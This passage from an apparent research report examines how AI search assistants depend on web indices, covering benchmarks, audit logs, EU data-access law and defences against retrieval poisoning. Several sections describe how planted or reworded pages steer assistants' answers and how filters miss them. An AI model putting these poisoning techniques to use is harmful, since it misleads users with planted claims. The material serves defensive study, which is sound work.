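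*The FACTS Leaderboard*, a benchmark Google published in December 2025, uses the opposite design. It asks every model 1,884 questions and gives each the same Brave search tool, with the same description of how to use it. Gemini 3 Pro got 83.8% right with an average of 3.4 searches per question, and GPT-5 got 77.7% with 4.3. Because both searched Brave, the gap must come from how they wrote queries, read the results and used what they had learned in training.

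Having every model search with Brave makes the models comparable but doesn't test the index. If Brave lacks a page, no model can find it, and the scores don't show whether a question was hard or the index had a gap. The scores may also not reflect how the commercial products perform, since Gemini normally searches with Google.

Repeating FACTS with a second supplier would turn it into a swap test. With 1,884 questions and the same 19% of outcomes changing, the margin of error on the net difference would be about 2 percentage points, compared with nearly 4 in the invented example. But the questions would probably understate the differences between indices. Google built 1,200 of them from Wikipedia, which any large index should include, and kept only questions whose answers were unlikely to change within five years. That leaves out breaking news, which some indices may add much faster than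 others. Reviewers also used Google to check the answers, which could favour Google's index.

### What a usable log records

To trace an answer back to an index, an auditor needs a log of the queries the model issued, the supplier that received each one, and the results in the order they were returned. The log should include the results' snippets as well as their addresses, because a model may answer without opening a page. It should also record the pages the model opened or tried to open, any filters that removed results, and the time and location of each search.

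The main developer interfaces return only part of this:

| Record | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google's Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Supplier | No | No | Google |
| Results | Ranked addresses, on request | Addresses, titles and page dates | Addresses of the sources used, without ranks |
| Text the model received | No | Encrypted, except for cited passages | No |

OpenAI logs each action, such as opening a page, and the auditor can set a location with OpenAI or Anthropic. Perplexity's public website displays queries and sources, but Chen and Koudas couldn't replay its searches through the developer interface. For two months in 2026, ChatGPT's consumer app revealed more than any of these interfaces because its data included the supplier of each result.

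A log can omit pages the model cited even when the number of logged pages matches the number of citations. In Strauss and colleagues' 2025 data, GPT-4o typically logged two visited pages and cited two, but 7% of its citations didn't appear in the logs. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had trimmed the logs. OpenAI's disclosure seems to have improved since then. In Chen and Koudas' test the following year, its interface listed 26 pages per question on average, and the lists included all 22,315 pages the model cited.

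Claude's newer search tool uses code to filter results before the model reads them, and Anthropic lets developers leave the raw results out of the response. An auditor should keep the raw results and save the code's output, or the log won't show what the code discarded.

Strauss and colleagues want providers to return a standard trace that follows each page from query to citation under a permanent identifier. They point out that existing monitoring software can record this. Auditors could use a standard trace to compare assistants, but they would still have to trust the provider to include everything.

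### Personalization, change and suppliers' terms

ChatGPT personalizes its searches, so two people may get different results for the same question. Anonymous sessions remove most of this variation, but they only show what a user with no history would see. Location is easier to test. In Busch-Geertsema and colleagues' study, switching between Germany and the United States usually made little difference, but it noticeably affected about one question in six for at least one assistant. Volunteers can also donate their real conversations, as they did for Amani and colleagues.

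Search results also change while the audit is under way. Chen and Koudas found that 40% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages on the same site persisted after two weeks, and 14% after ten. An auditor who returns later may not be able to open the cited pages. Seo and colleagues could not download 36.8% of the cited pages in their study, including 67.9% of those on forums, mostly because the sites blocked automated visitors. They estimate that including the missing pages would have raised the rate of unsuitable sources by 7–9 percentage points. Saving pages at the time of the answer reduces the problem, but doesn't help with sites that block the auditor from the start.

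Suppliers' terms can limit what an auditor stores or shares. Selvam and Ghosh published their code and derived results but withheld the raw search results and page text, citing provider policies and site owners' rights. Other researchers can rerun the test, but the web will have changed, and they can't check how the original evidence was labelled. An auditor should read the terms before collecting anything and ask the supplier for permission to show the full records to at least one outside reviewer.

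Auditors face a similar trade-off when choosing how to query assistants. Chen and Koudas used official developer interfaces and followed the interfaces' terms of use, but acknowledge that the consumer apps may behave differently. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues tested the public websites through Bright Data, a commercial data-collection company. This is closer to what people see, but adds another intermediary that could affect the results.

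### The ethics of test pages

People can also find a marked page on the public web, so an invented keyboard is a more reasonable subject than an invented treatment, which could hurt someone who believes the page. The auditor should avoid real people and companies, and make sure nobody can buy the product. A notice that the page is a test would protect readers, but it might also lead the assistant to ignore the page. One compromise is to make the claim too trivial to harm anyone who believes it and publish an explanation when the test ends.

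Deleting the page may not end its influence, since some platforms in the Fudan study still cited posts four days after the researchers deleted them. The auditor should ask search engines to remove stored copies and keep checking the answers. Where a company has separate crawlers for search and training, as OpenAI does, the auditor can block the training crawler from the start.

Posting on Reddit or editing Wikipedia is harder to justify than using one's own site, because volunteers have to clean up and other users haven't agreed to take part. Emulating the edits, as the Cornell Tech researchers did, misleads no one and still answers most questions about how a model handles planted text.

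### Researcher access under EU law

Some of the evidence an auditor would want, such as how ChatGPT divides searches between suppliers, exists only inside companies. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to request it from the largest online services. Article 40(4) covers non-public data for research into "systemic risks", which include harm to elections, public health and media pluralism. Article 40(12) covers public data and is open to a wider group of researchers.

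These rights don't yet apply to ChatGPT, but they soon will. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The additional duties apply by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Google Search and Bing already had this status. Researchers can't use Article 40 to demand search records from Claude or Perplexity because neither has it.

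How much of ChatGPT the designation covers is also unsettled. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that it is based on the 159.1 million Europeans who use ChatGPT's search function, while many conversations involve no search. They argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If regulators disagree, a researcher might get records of ChatGPT's searches but not the answers it gave to the same questions with search off.

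Article 40(4) has produced very little so far. It took effect in October 2025, 20 months late, and the non-profit AlgorithmWatch filed one of the first requests that week. Its *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains that the group wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at Google's summary. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe the group as already using its access. But *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search* (Bruns, 2026) reports a September keynote in which Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said regulators had not approved any 40(4) requests. Weller's account is more recent and covers all applications, so AlgorithmWatch had probably applied but not yet received data.

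The conditions explain part of the delay. Applicants must have plans for managing and securing the data, be free of commercial interests, and apply separately for each service. The regulator in the company's EU home country, which is Ireland for most large platforms, makes the final decision. Applicants must also describe data they have never seen, which is especially hard for search engines because outsiders know less about their internal records than about social networks' records. An index auditor could start by asking for the number of searches sent to each supplier, the dates when sites were dropped or demoted, and the results of internal swap tests.

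Article 40(12) may be less useful for auditing assistants than it sounds. Platforms already disagree with researchers about what counts as public data, and an answer ChatGPT writes for one person isn't obviously public. Enforcement can also be slow. In July 2026 the Commission gave X another six months to carry out its plan for transparency and researcher access, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

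Regulators can seek information that researchers can't get. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists requests for information and formal investigations among the European Commission's enforcement measures. In April, Italy's media regulator asked the Commission to investigate Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode after a complaint from newspaper publishers (Reuters, *Italy's media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools*, 2026).

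The Act also requires the largest services to publish risk assessments and independent audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library that lets people search these documents with an AI assistant and get page-level citations. OpenAI will have to produce the same kinds of documents for ChatGPT, but the Act's risk categories are broad, so an auditor may not test what happens when ChatGPT changes its index.

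## What source diversity requires technically

Adding sources makes an answer more reliable only if their errors are independent. Three assistants may all search the same index, and ten pages may all repeat the same press release, so counting assistants or pages can greatly overstate the amount of independent evidence.

### Algorithmic monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use the term algorithmic monoculture to describe many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop if every field has the same variety. They prove that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

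In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for both firms. If both use the vendor, the second firm to hire takes the next name on the same list, with the same errors, instead of adding an independent judgement. Under two conditions that some common ranking models meet, there is always a level of vendor accuracy at which each firm does best by using the vendor, even though the two together would hire better people if neither did.

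The proof doesn't transfer directly to AI assistants, because a candidate can accept only one job but any number of assistants can cite the same page. Even in hiring, the harm may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there. The gap between private and collective interest does transfer. Each developer has good reason to buy the best index available, but when they all buy the same one, users lose a second opinion and the developers bear none of that loss.

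Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extend the idea to systems that share only some components. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that such systems will more often fail the same people. They test this by dividing the observed rate at which all the systems fail together by the rate expected if failures were independent, so a ratio of 1 means no excess. Sharing training data reliably raised this ratio. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects depending on how it was adapted.

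A search index is a shared component in the same sense. The mixed results suggest that assistants with a common index don't necessarily make identical mistakes, which fits the evidence that Google's own AI products cite different pages. Diversity also doesn't have to reduce accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reviews research in which equally accurate models disagree about individual cases. Similarly, Selvam and Ghosh's three search suppliers had similar totals but helped with different questions.

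### Checking one assistant against another

In an invented example of a common cause, three assistants each answer 10% of questions incorrectly. In the first scenario, their errors are independent. In the second, a shared index causes all three to answer the same 5% of questions incorrectly, and their other errors are independent.

| | Independent errors | Shared index |
|---|---|---|
| All three are wrong | 0.1% | 5.0% |
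| The second is wrong when the first is | 10% | 53% |
| The third is wrong when the first two are | 10% | 95% |

In the first row, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, if their errors are independent. When they share an index, the common errors alone contribute 5%, and the independent ones add almost nothing. Bommasani and colleagues' ratio would be about 50.

A user who asks a second assistant would catch 90% of the first one's errors if the two assistants' errors are independent, and 47% if they share an index. In the shared-index case, a third assistant using the same index would hardly help, because nearly all the errors that survive the first check come from the index. If the first two assistants agree on a yes-or-no question, the risk that their answer is wrong falls from 10% to 1.2% with independent errors but only to 5.8% with a shared index, which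 is probably a much smaller drop than the user assumes.

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme version of this check in *TriShieldRAG*. They gave the same five passages to three models from different vendors (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2) and had them vote on 100 questions. With no planted passages, the models' agreement averaged 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. When all five passages supported a false answer, agreement was 0.96 and the panel gave that answer 99% of the time. On several questions with a mixture of passages, Claude found the right answer or pointed out the conflict, but the two smaller models outvoted it. Using models from three vendors therefore gives little protection if they all read the same results.

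Separate indices would remove only some of the shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data and similar training methods as possible reasons.

Joint errors don't always have a common cause, either. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models may fail together because some questions are hard. In another invented case, three assistants with nothing in common each err on 2% of easy questions and 18% of hard ones, and half the questions are hard. Each errs on 10% overall, but all three are wrong on 0.29% of questions, almost three times the 0.1% that multiplying their average error rates would predict. An auditor needs to allow for difficulty before attributing joint errors to a shared index.

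### Merging the rankings of two indices

A developer who buys results from two indices has to combine two ranked lists. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, proposed a formula that needs only each page's rank:

score(d) = Σ 1/(60 + rank)

The sum covers every index that returns page d. A page ranked fifth in both indices scores 2/65, or 0.031. A page ranked first in one index and missing from the other scores 1/61, or 0.016, so it ranks lower. The constant 60 limits how much a single unusual ranking can raise a page's score by placing it first. Cormack and colleagues chose 60 in a pilot test, where nearby values worked about as well. In their experiments, the method beat the best individual search system by 4–5% on average, though they measured whether pages were relevant, not whether they were true.

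With two lists of ten, any page on both lists beats any page on only one, because even two tenth places score 0.029, more than a single first place. This lowers the rank of a planted page that ranks high in only one index. But if the lists share only three pages, the planted page can still come fourth, and an assistant that reads ten results will still read it.

If both indices carry the planted text, the method makes things worse. If the seller's page about Ulvexa ranks first in both, it gets 2/61, or 0.033, the highest possible score. This is quite likely for an invented product, because both companies crawl the same public web and neither has any other page about it to return. The seller could also put the same text on two sites, and the formula would treat the copies as unrelated pages.

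Fusion can also penalise good pages for reasons unrelated to quality. A Reddit thread licensed by only one of the two index owners cannot score above 0.016. Yet pages found in only one index are a large part of what a developer gains by paying for a second.

The formula also requires ranked lists, which Microsoft's replacement for the Bing API and Google's Vertex AI don't give developers.

### Answering from each page separately

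In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an assistant writes answers from retrieved text. It normally reads all its search results together, so one page can affect how it interprets the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence called RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer the question once from each passage alone and then combining the answers.

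For a question with fixed options, the system can count votes. Suppose nine pages discuss whether Ulvexa is safe for children, and seven lead to "no" and two to "yes". If an attacker rewrites two of the seven pages, "no" still wins 5 to 4, but if the attacker rewrites three, "yes" wins 5 to 4. This arithmetic holds whatever the attacker writes, so it gives a guarantee that a test against particular attacks can't. Adding pages is a weaker attack than rewriting them, since four extra votes for "yes" would still lose 7 to 6. But if the system reads only nine pages, each added page also pushes one out, which can have the same effect as a rewrite.

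Open-ended answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "the highest mountain is named Everest" are different strings. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and has the model write a final response from the frequent ones without seeing the passages. Another version adds up the probabilities of each possible next word across the separate runs.

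Xiang and colleagues tested the system with ten passages from Google, one of which an attacker could control completely. They could guarantee a correct answer for 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions. Two actual attacks produced the attacker's chosen answer in at most 15% of cases, compared with more than 90% in the worst cases without the defence. The guarantee disappears once five of the ten passages are bad. The models tested are now old, but the voting argument doesn't depend on the model's age.

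*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) replaces the keyword count with a search for contradictions. A second, smaller model compares every pair of separate answers, and the system keeps the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another. The main model then reads those pages in full. Without an attack, GPT-4o-mini got 66% of one set of factual questions right with this method, compared with 60% with RobustRAG and 67% with no defence. When an attacker controlled the first of ten results, it got 60% right with ReliabilityRAG, 58% with RobustRAG and 31% with no defence.

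If two sets are equally large, ReliabilityRAG chooses the one with higher-ranked pages, assuming that a good search engine is hard to fool. A version for longer lists also samples highly ranked pages more often. In a test with 50 results, a malicious page reached the final set for 61% of questions when it ranked first and for under 1% when it ranked last. Favouring highly ranked pages makes sense if the attacker is an outsider who struggles to rank well. However, it does not protect against the index owner, who decides the ranking, and it gives more influence to whoever reaches first place. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that on questions with several legitimate viewpoints, the method will favour the view of the top-ranked pages.

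Two newer defences represent texts as embeddings and look for the region where most of them lie, instead of counting votes. *PRA-RAG* (2026) reports 68% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate on one dataset when a fifth of the passages were poisoned. *RAGSentinel* (2026) uses a type of average that a minority of extreme values can't move far. Both still need most of the retrieved passages to be unpoisoned.

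### Pages and independent origins

All these guarantees depend on how many passages an attacker controls, and one person can write many. Suppose the Ulvexa vote went 7 to 2 the other way, with seven pages by the seller calling it safe and warnings from a pharmacist and a regulator. The same guarantee would then protect the seller's answer, because three of the seller's pages would have to change before the system gave the right one. Xiang and colleagues consider it unlikely that an attacker could take over all the top results. That is reasonable for vitamin D, but the Fudan researchers bought 13 posts on five sites for $14.

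Honest copying has a similar effect. If nine newspapers print the same news agency report, they add little to the evidence for it.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves with an example that text alone can't always reveal whether one report copies another or is independent of it. Two reports each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question that starts at even odds, and both answer "yes". If the second report is a copy, the chance that "yes" is correct stays at 70%. If it is independent, the chance rises to 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%. Because the reports look the same in both cases, no rule based only on the reports can give the correct probability in both.

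Between a pure copy and a fully independent report, Bara uses an effective number of reports:

effective number = m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

Here m is the number of reports and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Nine pages with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 9/5, or 1.8, independent ones, and adding more pages with the same correlation can never bring the total above two. The formula is exact only in a simple model where all reports are equally reliable and equally correlated. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) applies it to AI forecasters. Copies of the same model had an average error correlation of about 0.68, so by this formula ten of them are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

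Bara also tested a formula that treats estimates as independent whether or not they share a source. A small language model read invented memos and estimated a fictional company's revenue, and the formula combined its estimates. The formula's 95% intervals contained the true revenue 94% of the time with one estimate, but only 26% of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo, because the intervals had become far too narrow. With 16 estimates from 16 separate memos, the intervals contained the true revenue 93% of the time.

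### Tracing copied text

Researchers studied copying between websites long before AI assistants existed. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and Dong, 2009) sets out the problem of discovering which web sources depend on one another. *Data Fusion* (2015) describes one solution, which uses the values that sources share to detect copying. If two sites both give the correct height of Everest, that isn't evidence of copying, but if both give the same unusual wrong height, one probably copied the other or both copied a third.

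*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that the method has few mistakes to work with when sites copy from an accurate source, and that it can misread indirect chains, in which one site copies another that copied a third. The method also needs some idea of the truth to recognise a mistake, so systems that use it estimate the facts and the copying together, updating each estimate in turn. On a topic like Ulvexa, where every page comes from the seller, there may be nothing to reveal the mistakes.

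A simpler approach is to remove pages that resemble one another, but language models can cheaply reword a text. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, tested filters on groups of six planted passages. A filter based on shared words caught every group of near-identical copies and none of the reworded groups. A filter based on embeddings did better, at a price:

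| Similarity needed to flag a pair | Reworded groups caught | Honest pairs on the same topic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The results of similarity filtering depend on the texts. In *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026), a similarity threshold of 0.95 would have flagged none of 588 planted documents, each written to push one side of a debate, and six of 1,478 documents by human authors. In a further test, Bara used groups of four reports to measure the effects of wording and origin separately. Changing only the wording made a similarity filter count 1.4 more sources on average, while quadrupling the real number of sources changed its count by 0.04.

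Rewarding pages for agreeing with one another can favour the copies. Mohanty and colleagues expected their consistency score to rank honest passages higher until planted ones made up half the results. On one dataset, planted passages ranked higher once they made up 21% of the results, because passages that argue for one planted claim share more words than pages by separate authors do.

The alternative is to record where information came from, for example by tracing a news story to its agency or a health claim to its clinical trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) counts medical evidence as independent only if it comes from a different study, trial or group of participants. It reports that language models give too much weight to further evidence from the same trial, and that recognising the connection isn't enough to prevent this. So a system that traces origins also has to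 adjust how much weight the evidence gets.

Origin records can also be incomplete. Bara points out that two documents with different recorded sources may share an unrecorded one, and that a publisher who benefits from looking independent has a reason to hide the connection. A journalist may have good reasons to keep a source secret. Bara suggests using cryptography to prove that two reports have different sources without naming those sources, but leaves the design to future work.

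### Weighting sources by reliability

A system can also give some sources more influence than others. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a fixed weight for its type. Peer-reviewed research gets 0.95, government pages 0.90, established news 0.75, blogs 0.50, user-generated content 0.40 and AI-generated text 0.30. A blog post with a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.45, so it ranks below a journal article with a similarity of 0.50, which scores 0.475. The weights are assumptions about health information, not measurements, and they would work poorly for a question about cancelling a subscription.

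*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) instead gets an answer from each source and weights the votes by estimated reliability. Equal weights give an ordinary majority vote, and good estimates should improve on it. Checking sources by hand takes a lot of work. Estimating reliability from how often sources agree takes less, but it gives too much weight to groups of sites that copy one another unless the system also detects the copying.

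Weighting sources doesn't remove the need to trace where they originate. Suppose the fixed weights above were used to count votes, and the seller's seven pages were forum posts while the two warnings came from government sites. The seller's claim would still win, by 7 × 0.40 = 2.8 to 2 × 0.90 = 1.8. If the system recognised that the seven posts had one author and counted them once, the claim would lose by 0.4 to 1.8. Whoever sets the weights also gains some of the control over answers that diversity was supposed to spread, as with DeepSeek's tiers of approved sources.

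### What diversity costs

At Brave's cheaper 2025 price of $5 per 1,000 queries, sending 100,000 searches a month to a second index supplier would add about $500 a month. Answering from each page separately requires more model calls, since ten pages need ten short answers before the final one.

The delays in published tests are small. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an undefended system. ReliabilityRAG raised the median time for one small model from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds with ten passages, and from 0.25 to 1.32 seconds with fifty. Those models read short passages on a single fast chip. The delay would probably be longer for a commercial assistant that opens long pages and searches repeatedly, although its users already wait several seconds.

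Defences can reduce answer quality more than speed. When Llama 2 wrote biographies, RobustRAG's keyword method lowered its score from 71.8 to 62.2 out of 100, because keywords lose much of what a passage contains. ReliabilityRAG mostly avoids this, scoring 80.1 with GPT-4o-mini against 81 without a defence. Defences can also discard good evidence when there is no attack. Mohanty and colleagues' system dropped a legitimate document on 11 of 100 questions because its three models had phrased the same fact differently.

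Questions that require combining pages are harder. A parent may want to know whether Ulvexa is safe with a child's asthma medicine. If one page lists the ingredients and another describes an interaction, the answer requires both. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions answerable from a single passage, and suggested splitting complex questions into simpler parts.

### Whether more sources let in more bad ones

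More sources can easily make an answer worse. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015) collected data from many sites in two fields where its researchers expected clean information, and found many poor sources and a lot of inconsistency. In a hypothetical example, if three independent sources are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. Adding two sources that guess at random lowers that to 82.4%. Ignoring those two restores the original figure, but the system first has to identify them.

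An assistant also can't rely on good pages to outweigh bad ones. According to Mohanty and colleagues, the PoisonedRAG attack, which plants five passages per question, still succeeded 41% of the time when the model read 50 passages. RobustRAG, by contrast, limits each passage to one vote, so it became more accurate and more robust as the number of passages grew from 2 to 20, though the gains were smaller after ten.

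The effect of a second index likewise depends on how the assistant combines the results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each index returns the page with the true answer for 80% of questions and a planted page for 5%, independently of the other:

| Pages the assistant accepts | True page available | Planted page available |
|---|---|---|
| From one index | 80% | 5% |
| From either of two | 96% | 9.75% |
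| Only those in both | 64% | 0.25% |

Accepting pages from either index finds more true pages but nearly doubles the exposure to planted text. Requiring a page to appear in both almost eliminates planted text but loses a fifth of the true pages that one index would have found. If the same technique can get planted text into both indices, exposure under the stricter rule rises from 0.25% towards 5%, and the rule adds little protection for the true pages it loses. An assistant could reasonably choose the rule by subject, requiring both indices to agree on whether a supplement is safe for a child and accepting either when someone needs the manual for an old washing machine.

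## Access to indices through contracts, scraping and data-sharing orders

To merge results from two indices, a developer needs access to both. It can build an index, buy results under a contract, scrape another company's results pages, or receive data that a court or regulator has ordered a company to share.

| Route | Example of cost | What the outside index owner still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Build | $10 million for Perplexity's index | Nothing, if the new index can answer every query |
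| Buy results | $5 to $35 per 1,000 searches | Which pages it returns, their order, the price and the permitted uses |
| Scrape results | $9 to $25 per 1,000 searches | Which pages appear, their order, and the technical barriers to scrapers |
| Receive user data by legal order | In the EU, Google's extra costs plus a limited return | Only indirect influence, because people's clicks depend on what Google showed them |

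### Buying results

Google is closing its Custom Search JSON API, the one route to its index that any developer could use without negotiating. It no longer accepts new customers and will end the service on 1 January 2027. The API's documentation page lists a price of $5 per 1,000 queries and a limit of 10,000 queries a day. Within that limit, an assistant that runs three searches per question could answer about 3,300 questions a day for roughly $50. Google also offered a free tool for building small search engines, but since 20 January 2026 new ones can cover at most 50 domains, according to *Alternatives to the Google Search API* by Brave, which sells one of those alternatives.

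Heise's *Google is discontinuing its free web search index for developers* reports that a developer who wants Google's whole index now has to fill in a form and wait for a quote. Google publishes no prices for this access. In September 2026 it documented another interface that returns results from the full web, but every request needs an approved partner's ID, according to Parallel (2026), a company that sells web search to AI developers. Google can therefore turn a developer away, as it did OpenAI in 2024, without publishing any rule about who qualifies.

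Contracts also limit what a customer may do with the results. Google's terms for its programmable search tool have barred customers from filtering or reordering results, and from storing them except briefly. The ban on filtering and reordering rules out much of what a developer would want a second index for, because reciprocal rank fusion changes the order of results and a filter for copied pages removes some of them. Brave has sold storage rights separately from search access.

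An index owner can also use its contract terms to restrict a competitor's AI product. In March 2023, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had told at least two customers already paying for Bing results that feeding those results to their AI chat tools broke their contracts. Microsoft had threatened to cut off their access, according to the report.

### Independent indices

Brave is the largest independent supplier with a public price list. In 2025 it advertised an index of more than 30 billion pages. Testimony at Google's antitrust trial put Google's index at about 400 billion documents in 2020. The gap is large, though the counts aren't strictly comparable because companies treat duplicates and worthless pages differently. Brave pays for its index partly with advertising and sales of search results to customers such as Meta. It learns which pages matter from users of its browser who agree to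 share anonymous data, but it sees only a small fraction of the searches and clicks that Google does.

Mojeek, a British company funded by private investors, has run its own crawler since 2004 and sells access to an index of several billion pages. No maker of a large AI assistant is publicly known to buy access, and an index of that size will miss many of the obscure pages needed to answer rare queries.

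The index that Ecosia and Qwant are developing belongs to European Search Perspective, a joint venture they set up in 2024. It began serving results in France in August 2025, and both companies planned to use it for more of their own searches before expanding to other languages. At that stage they still depended on Bing and Google for the rest.

A group of 14 European research institutions and computing centres began building the Open Web Index in 2022 with €8.5 million from the EU, which is close to what Perplexity spent on its index. The group publishes index files that others can download and turn into search engines. Developers can inspect and rerank everything in those files, which gives them more freedom than any contract with Google. But they have to provide the ranking software and the servers themselves. The public funding was also for a research project, not for crawling the news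 every few minutes indefinitely.

### The lawsuit against SerpApi

A developer that Google turns away can still buy Google's results from a scraping company. SerpApi charges roughly $9 to $25 per 1,000 searches, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). Google charges $5, but customers pay SerpApi more because they need more searches than Google will sell them.

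In January 2025 Google introduced SearchGuard, a barrier to automated searches. It sends a small program to any browser it doesn't recognise, and the browser has to run the program and return information about itself. An ordinary browser does this without the user noticing, but most automated systems fail. Google alleges that SerpApi disguises its searches as human ones, passes the test once, and shares the resulting authorisation with machines around the world.

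Google sued SerpApi on 19 December 2025 under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law that forbids breaking a technical lock on a copyrighted work. In *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping*, Google's general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), wrote that SerpApi was overriding the choices of websites and rights holders about who should have access to their content. SerpApi replied that it provides only what anyone can see in a browser. The law allows at least $200 in damages for each act, and SerpApi calculated that the minimum would be $7.06 trillion based on Google's count of SerpApi's searches.

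On 20 July 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's whole complaint. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* explains the reasoning. The DMCA covers locks on copyrighted works, and Google had described its results as public information gathered from the web, only some of which came with copyrighted content. The judge permanently dismissed the claims about results without copyrighted content. For results with such content, such as a licensed picture in a Knowledge Panel (the information box beside the links), the law requires the lock to operate with the copyright owner's authority. Google had not alleged facts showing that it did, and the judge gave it 21 days to supply them.

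The ruling went partly in Google's favor. The judge held that Google could sue even though it doesn't own the pictures, that the conduct it alleged would count as getting around a digital lock, and that offering a service that does this is enough for liability, even if the service isn't sold.

Google filed an amended complaint on 10 August, which now named four sources of authority: its licence with Reddit, agreements with two unnamed partners, and its own privacy policy. SerpApi's *Google Tried Again. We're Moving to Dismiss Their Claims a Second Time* argues that none of the four mentions anti-bot technology. It adds that the only works Google identified were two photographs of baseball players, from 1921 and 1951, and that copyright protects neither. On 9 November the judge rejected all four sources and called the allegations about one of the unnamed partners "bare and conclusory".

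The judge again gave Google 21 days, until 30 November, to refile. If Google missed that deadline, the case would end for good. It is not yet clear whether Google refiled. Schwartz (2026) stresses in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the judge has not ruled scraping lawful, only that Google's complaints so far do not fit this statute.

To win its case, Google has to argue that its results pages are full of other people's copyrighted work. Meredith Rose of the non-profit Public Knowledge, quoted by Novaknown, thinks Google has talked itself "into a little bit of a corner", because publishers make much the same complaint about AI Overviews.

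Reddit has also sued under the same law. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), Reddit alleges that Perplexity used SerpApi to extract snippets of Reddit posts from Google's results and put them in a database for its AI answers. If this is true, a site's content can reach an assistant's answers through Google even when the site refuses to deal with the assistant.

None of these rulings requires Google to make scraping easy. After Google stopped showing 100 results on a page in September 2025, the data company DataForSEO found a workaround that cut its costs by 80%, but Google blocked the workaround within five days. A scraper's customers therefore depend on Google's choice of pages and on the scraper's ability to keep up with Google's defences, and no contract obliges Google to give them notice of a change.

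### The European order

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes special duties on very large platforms. Article 6(11) requires Google to give other search engines anonymized data, on fair terms, about what people search for, which results they see, how Google ranked those results, and what people click.

Google began offering such a dataset in March 2024, but almost nobody bought it. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) explains why. Google released the data quarterly, and it was on average 4.5 months old when customers received it. A query appeared only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months, so a question about a rare illness could be left out even if 29 parents had asked it.

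According to the European Commission, Google's method removed 90–100% of distinct queries. These were by definition the rare ones, so they must have made up a smaller share of all searches. But smaller search engines have the least data of their own on rare queries. Google also excluded AI chatbots that provide search.

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission adopted a binding decision specifying which search data Google must share. The Commission did not find that Google had broken the law, and it imposed no fine. Under the terms set out in its *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google must share people's queries, the addresses and positions of the unpaid results they saw, and how they interacted with those results. It does not have to share its ranking algorithm or its index, so recipients still have to crawl the pages themselves.

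An AI chatbot with a search function can qualify. Its owner must have offered search in the EU for the past two years or, if it is less than two years old, have raised more than €50 million. A new company that has raised only €5 million would therefore have to wait. The chatbot must also have averaged at least 50,000 monthly search users in the EU over the past year; ChatGPT has about 159 million. The rules exclude companies under EU sanctions and those controlled by a country that poses a serious cybersecurity or data-protection risk. An independent auditor must approve each recipient's safeguards before the recipient gets the full data, again within six months, and then every year.

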